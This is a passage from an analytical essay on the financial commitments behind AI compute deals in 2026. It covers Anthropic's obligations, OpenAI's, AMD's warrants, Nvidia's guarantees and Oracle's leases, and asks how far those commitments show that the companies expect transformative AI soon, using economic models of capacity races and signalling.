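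EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives $70.7 billion for the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion for the whole period to the end of 2030. Nearly all of the rest falls between 2031 and 2045. Subtracting one figure from the next shows when the burden is heaviest:

| Period | Obligations | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
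| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). At that rate, it earns about $68 billion a year, slightly less than its first year's obligations. From late 2027 it will need $117 billion a year for compute alone, 1.7 times its current revenue. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) similarly estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered the capacity.

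Revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, and two more quarters at that rate would bring it to almost $150 billion a year. Anthropic must have expected strong growth when it signed these contracts, but it didn't have to expect AI to be as consequential as the industrial revolution.

Reports often say that Anthropic must pay 80% of the total whether or not it uses the compute. That share comes from a confidential draft of the prospectus, which Reuters saw in September, when the total was $518 billion. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* lists the parts:

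- $161.2 billion for equipment leases related to the chip company Broadcom
- $111.1 billion for Google
- $110 billion for Amazon
- $31.4 billion for Microsoft
- up to $84.5 billion for Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX
- more than $20 billion for the chipmaker AMD

The Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts come to $413.7 billion, or 80% of the total. The xAI deal was largely cancelable with 90 days' notice.

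The 80% should not be applied to the $900.9 billion, because Anthropic signed or enlarged several deals in between. The best available substitute comes from the 2 November amendment. Radar Digital reports that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion was in agreements that one side could terminate or that depended on unmet conditions, such as a supplier finding finance or getting regulatory approval. The other $681.6 billion, or 76%, was in agreements without such terms. The first year's obligations are firmer, since only $4.3 billion of the $69.8 billion was conditional.

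Under its contract with Amazon, Anthropic has to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036 and pay any shortfall, according to Mint's *Explained*. If it used only $70 billion of services, it would still owe Amazon the other $40 billion. Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach.

By November, the combined minimum Anthropic owed Google, Amazon and Microsoft had reached $276.2 billion, but the company pays only as suppliers hand over the capacity (Sean 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). If a data centre opens two years late, its owner goes without two years of income, so the supplier carries much of the cost of delay. Anthropic carries the risk that demand is too low.

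### Why press totals range from $518 billion to $900 billion

The public version of Anthropic's S-1 of 26 October left out the total for its compute commitments, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), so reporters added up the contracts themselves. *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (Kahawatungu, 2026) summed the contracts with seven named suppliers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) combined cloud purchases with chip leases. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) started from a smaller set of commitments and added a future order of Google chips.

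| Total | Reported by | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | CNA | Six partners in the September draft |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of commitments and $125–150 billion of Google chips |
| $637 billion | Kahawatungu | Seven suppliers in the October filing |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | At least $475 billion of cloud purchases, plus chip leases |
| $807 billion | MarketWatch, cited by IBTimes UK | Firm commitments and possible spending |
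| $900.9 billion | Observer | Anthropic's own total on 10 November |

The $417 billion is probably a running total, since it covers various providers and terms of one to 20 years. Forlini instead describes it as a deal signed on 31 December 2025.

Most of the differences between the totals in the table come from what each reporter chose to count, so placing the totals in date order makes Anthropic's plans seem to grow faster than they did. The plans did grow between the September draft and the November amendment. The Google minimum rose by about $10 billion, the Microsoft minimum by $13.5 billion and the SpaceX maximum by $36 billion.

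Anthropic's $900.9 billion total excludes $150–175 billion of expected payments under agreements with no fixed price, according to Radar Digital. Including them would raise the total to at least $1.05 trillion, but a smaller share of it would be binding.

### How much Anthropic could lose

Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that the share offering in November raised roughly $79.4 billion more. The company therefore has around $211 billion to lose, a little under a quarter of the $895 billion it has promised to pay. The rest has to come from future revenue or new investors.

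Shareholders have more at stake on paper, because the market valued Anthropic at around $2 trillion on its first day of trading. But if demand collapsed, the shares would lose most of their value with or without the compute contracts. The contracts would add to shareholders' losses mainly by using cash that Anthropic could otherwise have kept. The added bet is therefore about $200 billion, not $2 trillion. That is still very large, and much better evidence of optimism than a press release.

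Customers have promised Anthropic far less than it has promised its suppliers. Kahn reports that Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue in June, and its obligations are now more than 80 times that amount. Many customers can also cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

Anthropic also owns little of the computing capacity it uses. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, compared with $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Other companies buy the chips and buildings, often with borrowed money, and lenders lend to them partly because Anthropic has promised to pay rent. If Anthropic stopped paying, the owners would have to find another tenant or sell the equipment.

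The deal with Anthropic leaves SpaceX, the supplier, especially exposed. Anthropic may spend up to $120.5 billion under the deal through 2029, but Infobae reports that Anthropic can end it with 90 days' notice from March 2027. If the spending were spread evenly over the 44 months from May 2026, 90 days would cost about $8 billion. The contract shows that Anthropic will risk about $8 billion at a time, and that SpaceX either thinks it could find another use for the chips or is willing to risk not finding one.

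Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) quotes an investor who calls the infrastructure companies the "biggest guaranteed winners". That seems too strong, because even a guaranteed payment depends on the customer's ability to make it. Mint's *Anthropic IPO* quotes Corey Quinn, a specialist in cloud contracts, who considers it almost certain that the parties will renegotiate the ten-year Amazon agreement before it ends. If he is right, payments due in the 2030s are weak evidence of what Anthropic expects to happen then, and obligations due by 2030 are a better measure of its confidence.

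### The suppliers and lenders behind Anthropic

Broadcom bears an unusual amount of the risk. In October, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic defaults and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom will cover the difference, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, which cites Fortune.

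Suppose Anthropic defaults while $40 billion is outstanding, and the equipment sells for $20 billion. Broadcom has to bring the proceeds up to 72.5% of the debt, which is $29 billion, so it pays $9 billion and the financiers lose $11 billion. If the equipment sells for $30 billion, Broadcom pays nothing and the financiers lose $10 billion. The financiers bear losses of up to 27.5% of the debt, and Broadcom bears anything beyond that, up to about $43 billion.

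An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that the Google-designed chips in this deal are harder to lease again than Nvidia's, because fewer customers can use them. This makes it more likely that the chips would resell at a low price and that Broadcom's guarantee would be needed.

Broadcom also lends Anthropic money for its lease payments. Under a March 2026 agreement, Anthropic can cover them by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares. The notes carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). A $1 billion lease payment covered this way would become a debt of $1.54 billion after five years.

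If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares on better terms. Broadcom evidently thought a disappointing outcome likely enough to set terms for it. This is vendor financing, in which a supplier funds its own customer, so a large chip order from Anthropic partly reflects Broadcom's confidence.

Google has made a similar promise to TeraWulf, the landlord of a Kentucky data centre. Mint reports that Google backs $19 billion of Anthropic's rent and will pay the remaining rent or a termination fee if Anthropic becomes insolvent. TeraWulf and its lenders can therefore go ahead without a firm opinion on AI, as long as they believe Google will be able to pay. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, warned that guarantees like these can protect individual lenders while concentrating the risk elsewhere in the financial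 system. Such guarantees also mean that much of the confidence in AI that these deals appear to show comes from the same few companies.

### OpenAI's changing total

OpenAI has published nothing as detailed as Anthropic has. It filed confidentially for a share offering, according to Tom's Hardware, so outsiders can't divide its plans into firm and optional spending the way they can with Anthropic's. They have to rely on totals from executives and press reports, and those totals have changed repeatedly.

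In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of about $1.4 trillion of commitments over eight years. In February 2026 the company gave investors a figure of about $600 billion through 2030. If the second total covers the five years from 2026 to 2030, the annual average fell by less than a third, from $175 billion to $120 billion. Many people took the change as a cut of more than half, but the first total covered about three more years.

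The plan may have barely changed. If spending grew by 23% a year, a total of $1.4 trillion over eight years would include almost exactly $600 billion in the first five. The two totals may also measure different things, because Altman's figure was the cost of a whole infrastructure programme, including parts that partners would pay for, while the February figure was for OpenAI's compute spending.

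Later reports raised the total to $750 billion and then to $856 billion. Either increase could reflect greater ambition or a later end date. At $120 billion a year, extending the $600 billion plan by two years brings it to $840 billion with no change in pace. The end date also makes a large difference to Anthropic's obligations, which total $451.6 billion through 2030 and twice that through 2045.

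None of OpenAI's totals should count as a binding commitment. When the company changed its total from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion, it announced no penalty or $800 billion write-off. Because OpenAI could revise its plan this easily, the totals are weak evidence of how much it was prepared to lose.

### From Nvidia's $100 billion to a guarantee in Ohio

Nvidia's proposed investment in OpenAI shrank in a similar way. In September 2025 the companies had a letter of intent for up to $100 billion, but they never turned it into a final agreement. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia at the time, said in January 2026 that the $100 billion had never been a commitment. In February Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion as part of a larger funding round.

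The $30 billion is evidence that Nvidia expected OpenAI to do well, or at least to keep buying chips. The other $70 billion turned out to be very weak evidence, because Nvidia could drop it without paying anything. Anyone who revised their forecast in September 2025 as though Nvidia had risked $100 billion should have reversed most of that change.

In Ohio, Nvidia took on a different kind of risk by guaranteeing the first phase of OpenAI's lease from SB Energy for up to $105 billion. Some reports put this phase at 5 GW and others at 4.25 GW, perhaps because only the larger figure includes cooling. The final, restructured terms use 4.25 GW.

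The guarantee covers about half of the 8 GW of planned computing capacity. For the other half, the landlord will have to rely on OpenAI's promise alone or find another guarantor before anyone builds it. At the typical $44 billion per gigawatt, building and equipping the first phase of 4.25 GW would cost around $187 billion, so the most Nvidia would have to pay is a little over half of the likely cost of even that phase.

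Nvidia's guarantee is stronger evidence than the earlier letter of intent, even though the amounts are almost equal. Nvidia could back out of the letter, but it will owe money under the guarantee if OpenAI fails to pay. Its likely loss is still far below the maximum, because the landlord could lease the site to someone else and Nvidia earns money on the chips in the meantime.

The landlord and its lenders were probably not sure that OpenAI could pay rent for 20 years, because otherwise they would have had little reason to ask for Nvidia's guarantee.

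### Why lenders prefer Oracle as the tenant

OpenAI has had trouble financing data centres of its own, and lenders have preferred projects in which Oracle signs the lease. In those projects, OpenAI promises to pay Oracle, Oracle promises to pay the landlord, and the landlord borrows against Oracle's promise. If OpenAI needs less compute than it expected, or can't pay, Oracle still owes the rent.

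A bank that lends on these terms is relying on Oracle, an established software company with many other customers, so its loan is very weak evidence of what it thinks of AI. Oracle is taking the risk on OpenAI, and its decision to put its own credit behind the leases is stronger evidence of belief in AI.

A bank may refuse to lend to OpenAI even if it thinks the company will probably succeed. Suppose a bank lends $100 million for a year at 8% interest and would recover nothing from a default. It gains $8 million if the loan is repaid and loses $100 million if not, so it needs a 93% chance of repayment to break even. A bank that thought OpenAI had an 85% chance of success would refuse the loan, while a shareholder who could multiply their money several times would invest at much lower odds.

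Oracle has tried to limit its exposure with its force majeure notice over Project Jupiter and by giving up the Abilene expansion. It is already committed to the existing Abilene buildings, but abandoning the 800 MW expansion cost it little.

### The deals compared

The binding share for Anthropic's total comes from the 2 November amendment.

| Deal | Amount announced | Amount binding | Who loses if demand fails | What happened |
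|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all obligations | $900.9 billion, to 2045 | About 76% without exit rights or unmet conditions | Anthropic up to its cash, then suppliers, lenders and guarantors | Anthropic raised about $79.4 billion from its share offering |
| Anthropic and Amazon | $110 billion, to 2036 | All of it, unless Amazon commits a material breach | Anthropic, or Amazon if Anthropic can't pay | In force |
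| Anthropic and SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, through 2029 | About 90 days of payments at a time from March 2027 | Mostly SpaceX | The maximum rose from $84.5 billion |
| Anthropic's Broadcom equipment leases | $161.2 billion | Nearly all | Anthropic, then financiers and Broadcom | Banks and Blackstone agreed to finance $63 billion of equipment |
| OpenAI's overall plan | $1.4 trillion over eight years | Unknown | Depends on each contract | About $600 billion through 2030, then reports of $750 billion and $856 billion |
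| Nvidia's investment in OpenAI | Up to $100 billion | None under the letter of intent | Nvidia, on what it invests | Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion |
| OpenAI's Ohio campus | 8 GW of computing capacity | A 20-year lease, with up to $105 billion guaranteed by Nvidia | OpenAI, Nvidia in the first phase, then SB Energy and its lenders | First 800 MW due by 2028 |
| Oracle's Abilene expansion for OpenAI | About 800 MW | Apparently none | Nobody, beyond the planning costs | Dropped, with Meta reportedly interested in the site |

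## What reasons to announce or buy compute have nothing to do with timelines?

A company can have good commercial reasons to order several gigawatts of compute even if it thinks transformative AI is decades away. It may have customers waiting, rivals to hold off, suppliers to persuade or investors to impress. A chipmaker or a state government may also be offering to pay part of the bill. Nearly all of these reasons still depend on someone expecting AI to bring in a lot of money.

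### Customers who are already waiting

The simplest reason to buy compute is that a company has more paying customers than it can serve. Anthropic reports in its prospectus that demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, according to Tom's Hardware. Its revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, because it had bought the capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, for a much smaller business than it turned out to have. A very large order in 2026 could simply make up for ordering too little in 2025.

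Waiting customers can't fully explain Anthropic's demand for compute, because most of its compute goes to other uses. In the first half of 2026, at most 27% of its $8.95 billion compute bill went on serving paying customers, and at least 66% went on training, research and internal use. Serving customers brought in $16.29 billion of revenue on $2.38 billion of costs, or almost $7 for each dollar spent. At that rate, moving a tenth of the compute used for training, research and internal use to customers would have brought in another $4 billion. The real gain would probably have been smaller, because the customers still waiting may be willing to pay less than average.

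Anthropic evidently expects better models to be worth more than the sales it gave up, but they don't have to be transformative to be worth that much. A company whose rivals keep releasing new models has to do the same just to keep its customers.

If a company buys compute to serve its current customers, its orders should fall when demand falls. Anthropic buys short-term compute at a higher price per unit when demand exceeds its capacity, and it would have no reason to keep paying that premium once it could serve everyone. A company buying for a transformative model it expected in a few years would keep ordering through a slump in sales.

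### Building first to keep rivals out

The economist Michael Spence showed in 1977 that an established firm can keep newcomers out by building more capacity than it needs, and in 1980 Avinash Dixit worked out when the threat to use that capacity is believable. Suppose each unit of a product costs $10 to supply, $6 for the plant and $4 to run it, and a newcomer's arrival would push the price down to $8. If the established firm has not built its plant yet, it would lose $2 a unit at that price, so it would give up part of the market. If it has already paid for the plant, every sale still earns $4 more than the running cost, so it will go on selling. The newcomer would pay the full $10 and lose $2 a unit, so it stays away.

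The threat works because the firm has already spent the money. A press release alone wouldn't have the same effect, since the firm could still change its mind.

A company may build capacity to discourage its rivals from expanding. *Lumpy Capacity Investment and Disinvestment Dynamics* (Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues, 2010) recounts how DuPont tried this in the early 1970s, when it had 40% of the North American market for titanium dioxide, a white pigment. DuPont began building a plant twice the normal size and went on to dominate the industry. It only had to expect that people would keep buying pigment.

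Besanko and colleagues also modelled two firms that add or remove capacity in large steps. Races to build first were most likely when the products were close substitutes, when capacity wore out quickly and when firms could recover much of their money by withdrawing capacity. British brickmakers, by contrast, avoided such races. They can't safely switch off a kiln, so a firm that overbuilt couldn't withdraw the extra capacity.

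AI compute has more in common with the industries where firms race to add capacity. Chips lose value fast, many customers can switch between competing models, and an owner can rent a surplus cluster to somebody else, as SpaceX did with Colossus 1. Being able to rent out surplus compute makes a race more likely and each purchase weaker evidence of what the buyer expects, because a buyer that turns out to be wrong loses less.

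A company that wanted to deter rivals would announce early and make its plans sound large and final, whereas one that secretly expected a breakthrough would have some reason to keep quiet, since publicity raises the price of land, chips and power. If the deterrence worked, rivals would cut their plans. But Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft raised their combined capex plans between January and July 2026, so if any of them was trying to deter the others, it failed.

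### How paper mills and carmakers reacted to each other's plans

Much like AI companies, pulp and paper firms add capacity in large increments and have to announce expansions years before they can use them. *Cheap Talk and Investment Rivalry in the Pulp and Paper Industry* (Christensen and Caves, 1997) studied announced expansions in eleven North American pulp and paper industries to find what led firms to abandon such plans.

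A rival's unexpected announcement made firms more likely to abandon their own projects in industries with many competitors, but more likely to finish them in industries dominated by a few firms. Christensen and Caves, as quoted by Besanko and colleagues, thought the second result pointed to "some sort of race to add capacity".

In a supplement to the study, Christensen and Caves estimate that projects firms announced without a date had about 31 times the odds of abandonment of otherwise similar projects with one. For example, if a dated project had a 10% chance of being abandoned, the same project without a date would have a 77% chance. Each unexpected project that rivals announced in the following year raised the odds of abandonment by about 25%, or about 63% in a version that counted only projects in the same region.

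Firms with a small share of the market announced more than their share of projects and abandoned more of them, partly because they more often had to build on a new site. A firm's record of finishing its earlier projects made no statistically clear difference. This slightly weakens the hope that AI companies will keep their announcements honest to protect their reputations, although the data on track records went back only to 1977.

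In AI, the big cloud companies resemble the firms in concentrated paper industries, so a rival's announcement may make them more determined to finish what they have started. The many small data-center developers looking for a tenant are more like the firms that gave up. A cloud company that completes a campus because a rival announced one has spent real money for a reason unrelated to when transformative AI arrives.

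The average project in the paper industry added 2.6% to the industry's capacity. Colossus 2 is projected to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents, about 7% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so one AI site can matter even more to competitors than one paper machine did.

Carmakers' production plans were informative even though announcing them cost almost nothing. *Information Sharing and Competition in the Motor Vehicle Industry* (Doyle and Snyder, 1999) compared the plans that four American carmakers published up to six months ahead with what they built between 1965 and 1995. A month ahead, General Motors planned to build an average of 338,600 cars, and it built 326,700, or 3.5% fewer. Strikes reduced its output by an average of 8,100 cars a month, which could account for most of the gap.

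When one carmaker announced a large production plan, its rivals tended to raise their own output. They also produced more than planned when a strike cut a competitor's output. Doyle and Snyder argue that rivals took a large plan as a sign of strong demand for cars in general, whereas a strike did not suggest that demand was weak and left them customers to win.

The rise in AI spending plans looks more like companies following each other than deterring each other. If each company treats the others' plans as evidence of demand, they may all order more without anyone learning anything new about future AI capabilities. The carmakers' plans were also much easier to check, because their accuracy became known within months. If an AI company promises a campus for 2030, it can take years for anyone to prove it wrong.

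Exaggerating their plans can even lead companies to build more. Corona and Nan (2013), in *Preannouncing competitive decisions in oligopoly markets*, model two rivals and find that when demand is fairly certain, both overstate their plans and then produce more than they would have without announcing. Demand for AI is far from certain, as Amodei's "cone of uncertainty" suggests, so the result may not apply here.

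### Getting to the front of the queue

When chips and power are scarce, a company may order early just to avoid going without. In July 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the shortage was forcing the company to choose which models to train and which products to expand (DeepLearning.AI, *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*). SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta buy from several chip suppliers to avoid bottlenecks. Tom's Hardware's *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* counts AMD as roughly the sixth source of chips for Claude, and puts Anthropic's first gigawatt behind orders from OpenAI and Oracle.

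Buying from several suppliers can inflate the reported total. Suppose a company needs 1 GW in 2028 and thinks that each of two suppliers has a 50% chance of delivering on time. If it orders 1 GW from each, it has a 75% chance of getting at least 1 GW on time, provided their delays are independent. The press will report 2 GW, although the company expected to need only one.

A company that ordered extra compute as insurance against a shortage would cancel, resell or sublet the surplus once the shortage eased, even if AI kept improving. Anthropic may face this choice in 2027, when it can end its SpaceX contract and new capacity from AMD and Broadcom should arrive. If Anthropic keeps everything, it probably needed the compute for customers or research. If it drops SpaceX as soon as the new chips are running, the contract was a way to get through a shortage.

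### Persuading suppliers to expand

An AI company that wants chips in 2029 needs a chipmaker to start adding capacity well before then, so it has a reason to exaggerate how many it will buy. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard theory of such situations in 1982, explaining when a message that costs nothing to send can still inform the person who receives it.

Suppose the right size for a chipmaker's expansion is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and only its customer knows the number. The customer always wants the chipmaker to expand by 10 more than that. If the chipmaker believed the customer's exact figures, the customer would add 10 to each, and the chipmaker would soon stop believing them.

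A vaguer message can still be credible. The customer says "small" when the right number is below 30 and "large" when it is above 30, and the chipmaker expands by the average of that range, 15 or 65. A customer whose number is exactly 30 wants an expansion of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it gains nothing by lying. Customers with lower numbers do better by saying "small", and those with higher numbers by saying "large".

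Hearing "large" therefore raises the chipmaker's estimate from 50 to 65, but the chipmaker can't learn anything more precise. If the customer wanted 25 more instead of 10, even "small" and "large" would carry no information, a result economists call babbling. Similarly, announcements of 6 GW and 10 GW may both mean only that a company wants a lot of compute.

Doyle and Snyder mention that talk can be more credible when the speaker has a reputation to protect, faces costs it can't recover, or has a second audience, such as investors. An AI company that exaggerates its needs to chipmakers also exaggerates its future bills to its lenders, which gives it some reason to be accurate. In a model by Gossner and Melissas (2003), where firms learn from each other about whether to invest, better-informed firms have more reason to tell the truth. That would make statements from a lab that has seen its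 own unreleased AI models more credible, although their model allows fully honest talk only about projects with a high surplus.

AMD hears such forecasts from its customers, and it said in its first-quarter 2026 results that those for systems built on its MI450 chips exceeded its initial expectations, according to The Energy Mag's *AMD, Anthropic Strike AI Chips Deal with up to 2 GW* (2026). AMD can't know which forecasts are inflated until it asks for binding orders.

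Buyers who mainly want to persuade suppliers will name large amounts for distant years and commit to only a small part of them. OpenAI's October 2025 deal with AMD fits this pattern. The companies announced up to 6 GW of chips, but AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a disclosure to American regulators, shows that OpenAI committed to buying only the first 1 GW. Utilities also have difficulty with speculative requests for grid connections.

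### How AMD helps to pay for its own sales

AMD also gave OpenAI a strong incentive to buy the other 5 GW. It issued a warrant that gives OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the first batch when AMD delivers the first gigawatt, and the full number only if purchases reach 6 GW. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, the last of which is $600. OpenAI has until October 2030 to use the warrant. The document calls the warrant a "material inducement" to sign the supply agreement.

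If AMD's stock reached $600 a share, OpenAI could pay $1.6 million for shares worth $96 billion. At Epoch AI's typical $44 billion per gigawatt, 6 GW of finished capacity would cost $264 billion, so the shares would cover about 36% of it. They would cover a larger fraction of the cost of the chips alone. *OpenAI Strengthens Ties With AMD*, also from DeepLearning.AI, puts the chip purchase at perhaps tens of billions of dollars, in which case the shares could repay most or all of it. AMD's other shareholders would bear the cost, because they would own a smaller part of the company.

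The warrant doesn't protect OpenAI if demand fails, since AMD's shares would then be unlikely to reach $600. In the earlier example, a company risks $10 billion to make $15 billion, so it needs a 40% chance of success. A warrant that pays an extra $4 billion on success lowers the required chance to about 34%. If the supplier absorbed $4 billion of the loss instead, it would fall to about 29%. OpenAI still had to be fairly optimistic to commit to the first gigawatt, but less so than the size of the order suggests.

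In July 2026 AMD announced that Anthropic will install up to 2 GW of AMD chips, with the first gigawatt starting in the first half of 2027, and that AMD will invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic "in the future". AMD's engineers will also use Claude widely, and AMD will presumably pay for it. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic expects the chip contract to exceed $20 billion, though the contract has no fixed dollar commitment.

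The same money can easily appear in several headlines. Suppose that AMD invests the full $5 billion and Anthropic spends exactly $20 billion on chips:

| Possible headline | Amount |
|---|---|
| AMD invests in Anthropic | $5 billion |
| Anthropic orders chips from AMD | $20 billion |
| AMD wins new sales | $20 billion |
| Total of the headlines | $45 billion |
| Money Anthropic has to find elsewhere | $15 billion |

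If Anthropic took AMD's investment as part of a larger funding round, the $5 billion would appear a fourth time. OpenAI's warrant can also lead to the same money being counted repeatedly. If OpenAI sold $10 billion of AMD shares and spent the proceeds on AMD chips, reports could mention a $10 billion stake, a $10 billion order and $10 billion of AMD sales, although the only new money came from the people who bought the shares.

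Gigawatts can also be counted twice. When AMD and Anthropic announced their 2 GW deal, they did not say which data centres would house the chips. If a landlord later announces a 2 GW campus for Anthropic, it may house the same chips. In that case, adding the two announcements would give 4 GW of compute instead of 2 GW.

AMD's investment is also weaker evidence of its faith in Anthropic than a $5 billion investment would normally be. If AMD keeps, say, 40 cents of every dollar of chip sales, it earns $8 billion on $20 billion of sales. As long as Anthropic paid for the chips first, AMD would be $3 billion ahead even if its Anthropic shares became worthless, while an outside investor would lose its whole investment.

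If supplier financing were the main reason for these purchases, customers would buy much less from suppliers that offered them none, and orders would tend to stop at the milestones in the contracts. AMD has offered warrants to OpenAI and Meta and an investment to Anthropic, so all three of its leading AI customers have received an incentive, according to Morningstar's *AMD*. Morningstar considers the Anthropic terms better for AMD than those of the earlier two deals. That suggests AMD no longer has to offer as much to win customers, but Anthropic's order is also only a third of the size.

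Nvidia's investment in OpenAI and its guarantee for the Ohio campus raise the same problem of double counting.

### Impressing investors

Investors can't see a company's internal forecasts, so they may treat its spending as a clue to them. In a model by Spiegel and Wilkie (1996), investors use the size of a firm's investment to estimate what the firm privately knows about its prospects. This gives a firm that needs their money a reason to invest more than its business requires, or at least to announce that it will.

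AMD's shares rose as much as 37% in early trading on the day it announced the OpenAI deal, Quartz reports. OpenAI also gained, because its warrant depends on AMD's share price, so both companies had a reason to announce 6 GW instead of the binding 1 GW. Investors seem to pay attention to the larger number. When Anthropic's order turned out to be for up to 2 GW, Morningstar thought some investors might be disappointed, since OpenAI and Meta had each announced 6 GW.

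A company that was using compute deals to raise money would announce most of them shortly before a funding round and scale them back soon afterwards. The timing of Anthropic's AMD deal doesn't show whether Anthropic was doing this, because the deal came eight weeks after the company raised $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation and three months before it published its prospectus. AI companies raise money and sign compute contracts so often that many deals will fall near a funding round by chance. A fair test would compare the number of deals in the months before and after each round.

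Large commitments can also put investors off. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* argues that companies preparing to sell shares want to show high future profits and low future debts, and a big compute contract raises both. Anthropic left the total of its commitments blank in its first public prospectus. If it had expected the size of its orders to attract buyers for its shares, it would probably have included the number from the start. Radar Digital reported that Anthropic added the total, $895.4 billion, in its amendment of 2 November, so the initial omission is only mild evidence against the fundraising motive.

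### Subsidies and political favour

A large announcement gives local politicians jobs and investment to talk about, and the company may get tax breaks or faster permits in return. OpenAI plans a 3.2 GW data centre in south-eastern Georgia, due to open in 2028. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* reports that OpenAI will probably spend at least $20 billion on the project to qualify for local building incentives, plus at least another $10 billion on construction, before it buys any chips.

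At Epoch AI's typical cost, a finished 3.2 GW site would cost about $141 billion, roughly seven times the threshold for the incentive. OpenAI would spend just enough to qualify if the incentive determined the project's size, so the incentive probably affected where OpenAI chose to build more than how much it wanted. It would be clearer still if a state withdrew its incentives. The subsidy had influenced only the location if OpenAI then moved the 3.2 GW to another state, but if OpenAI dropped the project, a good part of its apparent optimism had come from the subsidy.

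Announcements that companies make purely for political favour would tend to bundle old projects with new ones, give a single round total for many years and commit the company to very little. An incentive that requires OpenAI to spend $20 billion is better evidence that it intends to build, even though the company also wants the tax break.

### What a commercial motive still reveals

A commercial motive for buying compute doesn't remove all the evidence the purchase provides. No firm pays to keep rivals out of a market that it expects to stay small. Compute deals attract investors only if the investors think AI will be profitable, and AMD's warrant is worth most to OpenAI if AI drives AMD's shares up to $600. So even a purchase meant to deter rivals or help raise funds implies that somebody expects AI to be very valuable.

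However, AI can be valuable enough to justify large compute purchases without being transformative. Anthropic's compute obligations average $117 billion a year from late 2027 to 2030. If it kept earning $2.08 in revenue for each dollar of compute, as it did in the second quarter of 2026, it would have about $243 billion of revenue a year. That is about 3.6 times its third-quarter pace of $68 billion a year, and its revenue grew 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. It is also only about 0.2% of a world economy worth more than $100 trillion. Somewhat better models, sold to many more companies, could bring in that much without changing the economy as the industrial revolution did.

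Several motives can together explain a large compute deal even if each is too weak to explain it alone. Critics of the timelines argument sometimes offer only one motive, which an opponent can usually show is insufficient. As an invented example, suppose a belief in near transformative AI would be enough on its own to produce a given purchase 60% of the time, and a single commercial motive would be enough 20% of the time. If the two work independently, a company with both buys in 68% of cases and a company with only the commercial motive buys in 20%, so the purchase has a likelihood ratio of 3.4 in favor of the belief.

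With six such commercial motives instead of one, the company without the belief buys in 74% of cases and the company with it buys in about 90%. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.2, even though each motive explains little by itself.

In practice the motives aren't independent, because most depend on the same expectation of strong demand. In 2025 and 2026 customers were waiting, investors were eager and suppliers were offering shares, so nearly all the motives applied at once. An equally large binding order would be much better evidence that a company expected transformative AI if the company placed it after its customers had left and its suppliers had stopped helping.

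## How much compute would a company buy if it expected transformative AI soon?

A company that expects transformative AI within a few years may still order much less compute than that belief seems to justify, because too large an order could bankrupt it before the revenue arrives. Dario Amodei gave this reason in February 2026, when an interviewer asked why Anthropic wasn't buying more. He exaggerates parts of the argument, but it is sound enough that a modest order is weak evidence of long timelines.

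### The exchange between Patel and Amodei

In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said Anthropic's restraint in buying compute seemed rational only for a company with "more moderate timelines". Amodei expected a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years, meaning AI that matches Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can do the digital work that people do. Yet two months earlier he had stressed that Anthropic was scaling its compute more responsibly than its competitors. Patel reasoned that AI that good would earn trillions of dollars, so anyone who expected it should want the biggest data centre they could get.

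Amodei replied that he was much surer about the technology than about the revenue. He said that trillions of dollars might take one or two years to come in after the geniuses exist, or possibly five, though he doubted it would take that long. Even if an AI could invent a cure for every disease, the cures would still need clinical trials, factories and regulatory approval. Meanwhile, a company has to reserve data centres one to two years ahead.

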